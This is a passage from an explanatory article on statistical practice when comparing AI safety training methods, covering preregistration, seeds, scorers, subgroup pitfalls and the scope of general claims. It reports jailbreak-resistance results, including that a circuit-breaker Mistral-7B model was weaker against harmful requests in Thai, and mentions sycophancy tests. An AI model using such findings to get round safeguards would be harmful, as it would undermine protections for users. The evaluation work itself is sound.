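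Gringras publicly registered a plan to test sycophancy, then realized that the chosen questions tested factual recall instead. He registered an addendum with a new sycophancy test and kept the old questions as a control, so readers can see what changed and why. Wang and colleagues also wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of their study, but no independent party dated the notes, and the team planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore describe all of their analyses as exploratory.

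Choosing a well-known benchmark in advance doesn't remove every bias. Bean and colleagues point out that when a field spends years trying to improve its scores on one benchmark, methods that suit that benchmark become popular. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test questions. They recommend keeping some questions hidden. NIST has started an evaluation program that uses unseen test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

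The third rule is to test a method where the explanation for why it works implies that it should fail. For debate, that could mean using a judge as capable as the critic. For the confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, it could mean using a dataset where few of the answers are yes. If the method fails as predicted, researchers learn where its limits are. If it succeeds anyway, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete, and researchers shouldn't use that explanation to argue that the method will work in untested domains.

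### Training and scoring

Giving methods an equal tuning budget is different from giving them equal settings. Equal settings can put one method at a disadvantage, as DPO's usual $\beta$ probably did for SimPO. Similarly, the International Network says that evaluators who want to know what a model can do should look for a prompt that suits it, since a poor prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

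The number of seeds depends on how much the scores vary between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points for both methods, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points requires roughly

$$k\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. With $\sigma=2$, about what Li found for DPO in some experiments, detecting a 3-point difference takes about seven runs each, or eight after a correction for small samples. This covers only the variation from training, so the test also needs enough questions.

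A second scorer checks whether the first one favors a method's style. When Gringras replaced a model judge with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed. How much a second scorer matters depends on the prompts. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, unsafe rates varied most between scorers on HarmEval (a standard deviation of 19.7 points), whose creators had selected prompts for toxic wording, and least on StrongREJECT (10.7 points), whose creators had selected requests with specific, checkable answers.

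Using the same scorer for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, a scorer that looks only for refusal phrases would count the meaningless text that circuit breakers tend to produce as a successful attack, though the attacker gets nothing useful. The same scorer would give full credit to a model trained to say "I can't help with that."

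### Reporting the results

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues for reporting results separately for each combination of user, goal and context. Separate scores let readers apply their own weights. Publishing the result for every question is better still, because readers can then run paired tests and check whether a few unusual questions explain a large gap. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can work out what drives a benchmark score without such data.

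Researchers who claim that the ranking of two methods depends on the domain should test whether the ranking reverses between domains, as Gail and Simon did for medical treatments. To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers first choose a margin too small to matter, such as 2 points. They can then claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Gringras did this for a scaffold called ReAct, which lowered safety scores by 0.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent.

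That result was an average over models and benchmarks, and averages can hide large differences in opposite directions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a single risk score can let strong evidence in one area conceal a serious weakness in another. The break-even weight shows readers how far their mix of requests would have to differ from the paper's before the other method had the better average, but that average could still hide a serious weakness.

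### Rewriting an overbroad claim

A reader of Zou and colleagues' comparison of circuit breakers with R2D2 could easily conclude that circuit breakers are safer than adversarial training. This table narrows that claim step by step.

| Wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers are safer than adversarial training. | |
| Circuit breakers are safer than R2D2. | CAT and LAT are also adversarial training, and the comparison didn't include them. |
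| A Mistral-7B model with circuit breakers was safer than one trained with R2D2. | The evidence comes from one base model and one trained version per method. |
| The circuit-breaker model answered fewer harmful requests, according to HarmBench's classifier. | "Safer" could mean many things, and another scorer might disagree. |
| It answered fewer requests that another model had reworded, but more requests in Thai. | The ranking reverses between these domains. |
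| It also refused fewer harmless requests. | A model can resist attacks by refusing too much. |

With numbers, the final version takes two sentences: "According to HarmBench's classifier, a Mistral-7B model with circuit breakers answered fewer reworded harmful requests than one trained with R2D2 (23% vs. 60%), but more harmful requests in Thai (13% vs. 2%). The model with circuit breakers also refused fewer harmless requests (3% vs. 11%)."

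The full paper should add the intervals. With about 240 requests per test, the circuit-breaker model's lead on reworded requests is 28 to 45 points, and the R2D2 model's lead in Thai is 7 to 16 points. The test for a flip gives a p-value far below 0.001, even after correction for every pair of attacks and languages in the study. An abstract could say, "On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers resisted reworded requests better than R2D2 but did worse in Thai."

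### The cost of more testing

Training is usually the expensive part, and adding domains doesn't require more of it unless a team tunes a method separately for each domain. With ten tuning runs and eight final runs for each of two methods, the team needs 36 training runs whether it tests the models in 2 domains or 20.

For a large model, 36 runs may still be far too many. A team that can run each method only once can still publish the result, as long as the team describes it as a difference between two trained models and not between two methods. Running the full experiment on a smaller model is useful but can't replace running it on the large one, because rankings can change with model size. The International Network advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice.

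Most of the rules for reporting results take little work to follow. Naming the setup, listing separate scores and calculating a break-even weight take a few minutes, and a second scorer can work from saved answers.

### Choosing a single method

A developer who has to release one model, as most do, can still use a result that varies by domain, because the developer knows roughly what kinds of requests the model will receive, which the researchers don't know.

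If a product faced only reworded harmful requests and harmful requests in Thai, the two Mistral models would answer equally many when 23% of the requests were reworded. Allowing for sampling error, the circuit-breaker model clearly answers fewer if the reworded share is above about 32%, and the R2D2 model does if it is below about 15%. Between those shares, neither model clearly answers fewer, so the developer can choose on other grounds, such as over-refusal.

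The developer's estimate of the mix doesn't have to be precise. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility. If reworded requests could make up 40% to 80% of attacks, the circuit-breaker model has the lower attack success rate throughout that range. If the range were 10% to 50%, better data on real attacks would probably help more than another benchmark. A developer with many Thai users might want to fix the circuit-breaker model's weakness in Thai before releasing it, whatever its average attack success rate.

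### Star signs and other slices

Researchers can keep dividing a domain into smaller ones. For example, they can split harmful requests into cybercrime and fraud, then split fraud into phishing and fake invoices. A good method will appear to lose in at least one of them.

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Aspirin reduced deaths from vascular causes within five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign:

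| Deaths (%) | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| All other signs | 9.0 | 12.1 |

The table doesn't justify withholding aspirin from people born under Gemini or Libra, even though an ordinary interaction test on its figures gives a p-value of about 0.002. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the p-value to about 0.12. The test for a flip gives a p-value of 0.23 before any correction, because the difference in deaths among the roughly 2,800 Geminis and Libras is well within what chance could produce.

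The better method can score lower in some benchmark categories by chance. Suppose method A's true accuracy is 70% and method B's is 65% in each of 12 categories, and each category has 100 questions. The chance that B scores higher in at least one category is about 95%. Testing whether the ranking really reverses, with a correction for the number of categories, prevents most such mistakes. It also helps to state in advance why a category should behave differently. For example, requests in Thai might do so if the safety training was mostly in English.

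When researchers have no such reason, the overall result is often a better guide to a small category than the category's own score. They can combine the two. Let $\bar d$ be A's average lead, $d$ its lead in one category, $s$ the standard error of $d$, and $v$ the variance of the true leads across categories. A better estimate of the category's true lead is

$$\bar d+\frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(d-\bar d)$$

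If A leads by 5 points on average but trails by 4 in a category with 100 questions, $s$ is about 6.6. If the true leads typically differ from the average by 2 points, $v$ is 4 and A's estimated lead in the category is 4.2 points. With 2,000 questions in the category, A would instead trail by an estimated 0.8 points or so, because the category's own result gets more weight when there is more data. The statistical models that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe in a NIST report can do this kind of calculation and estimate $v$ from the data when there are enough categories.

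### When a general claim is justified

The simplest case is when one method does better in every domain the claim covers. If a product handles only five kinds of requests and method A clearly does better on all five, the product's developers can say that A is better for that product without knowing how it would do elsewhere.

A claim about all domains needs a sample of them. Suppose researchers choose $n$ domains at random and A wins in every one. The share of all domains where A doesn't win could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

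$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

That limit is 45% for five domains and 26% for ten, and getting it below 5% takes 59 domains. Even these figures are optimistic, because researchers rarely choose domains at random. They use existing benchmarks, which tend to cover subjects that are easy to score.

The same reasoning applies to base models, scorers and rival methods. In all ten comparisons that Wang, Qin and colleagues ran with their larger training set, models trained to reason before refusing did better than models trained on plain refusals. That supports a fairly broad claim across kinds of harmful requests, but only for two sizes of Llama 3.1 and only in comparison with training on plain refusals.

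A proof can extend a claim to tasks nobody has tested. For example, Song and colleagues' proof about when DPO is guaranteed to find the best model applies to any task that meets its assumptions. Researchers can check those assumptions on a new task, which may be easier than repeating the whole comparison. But such a proof can't show which method will score higher on a particular task.
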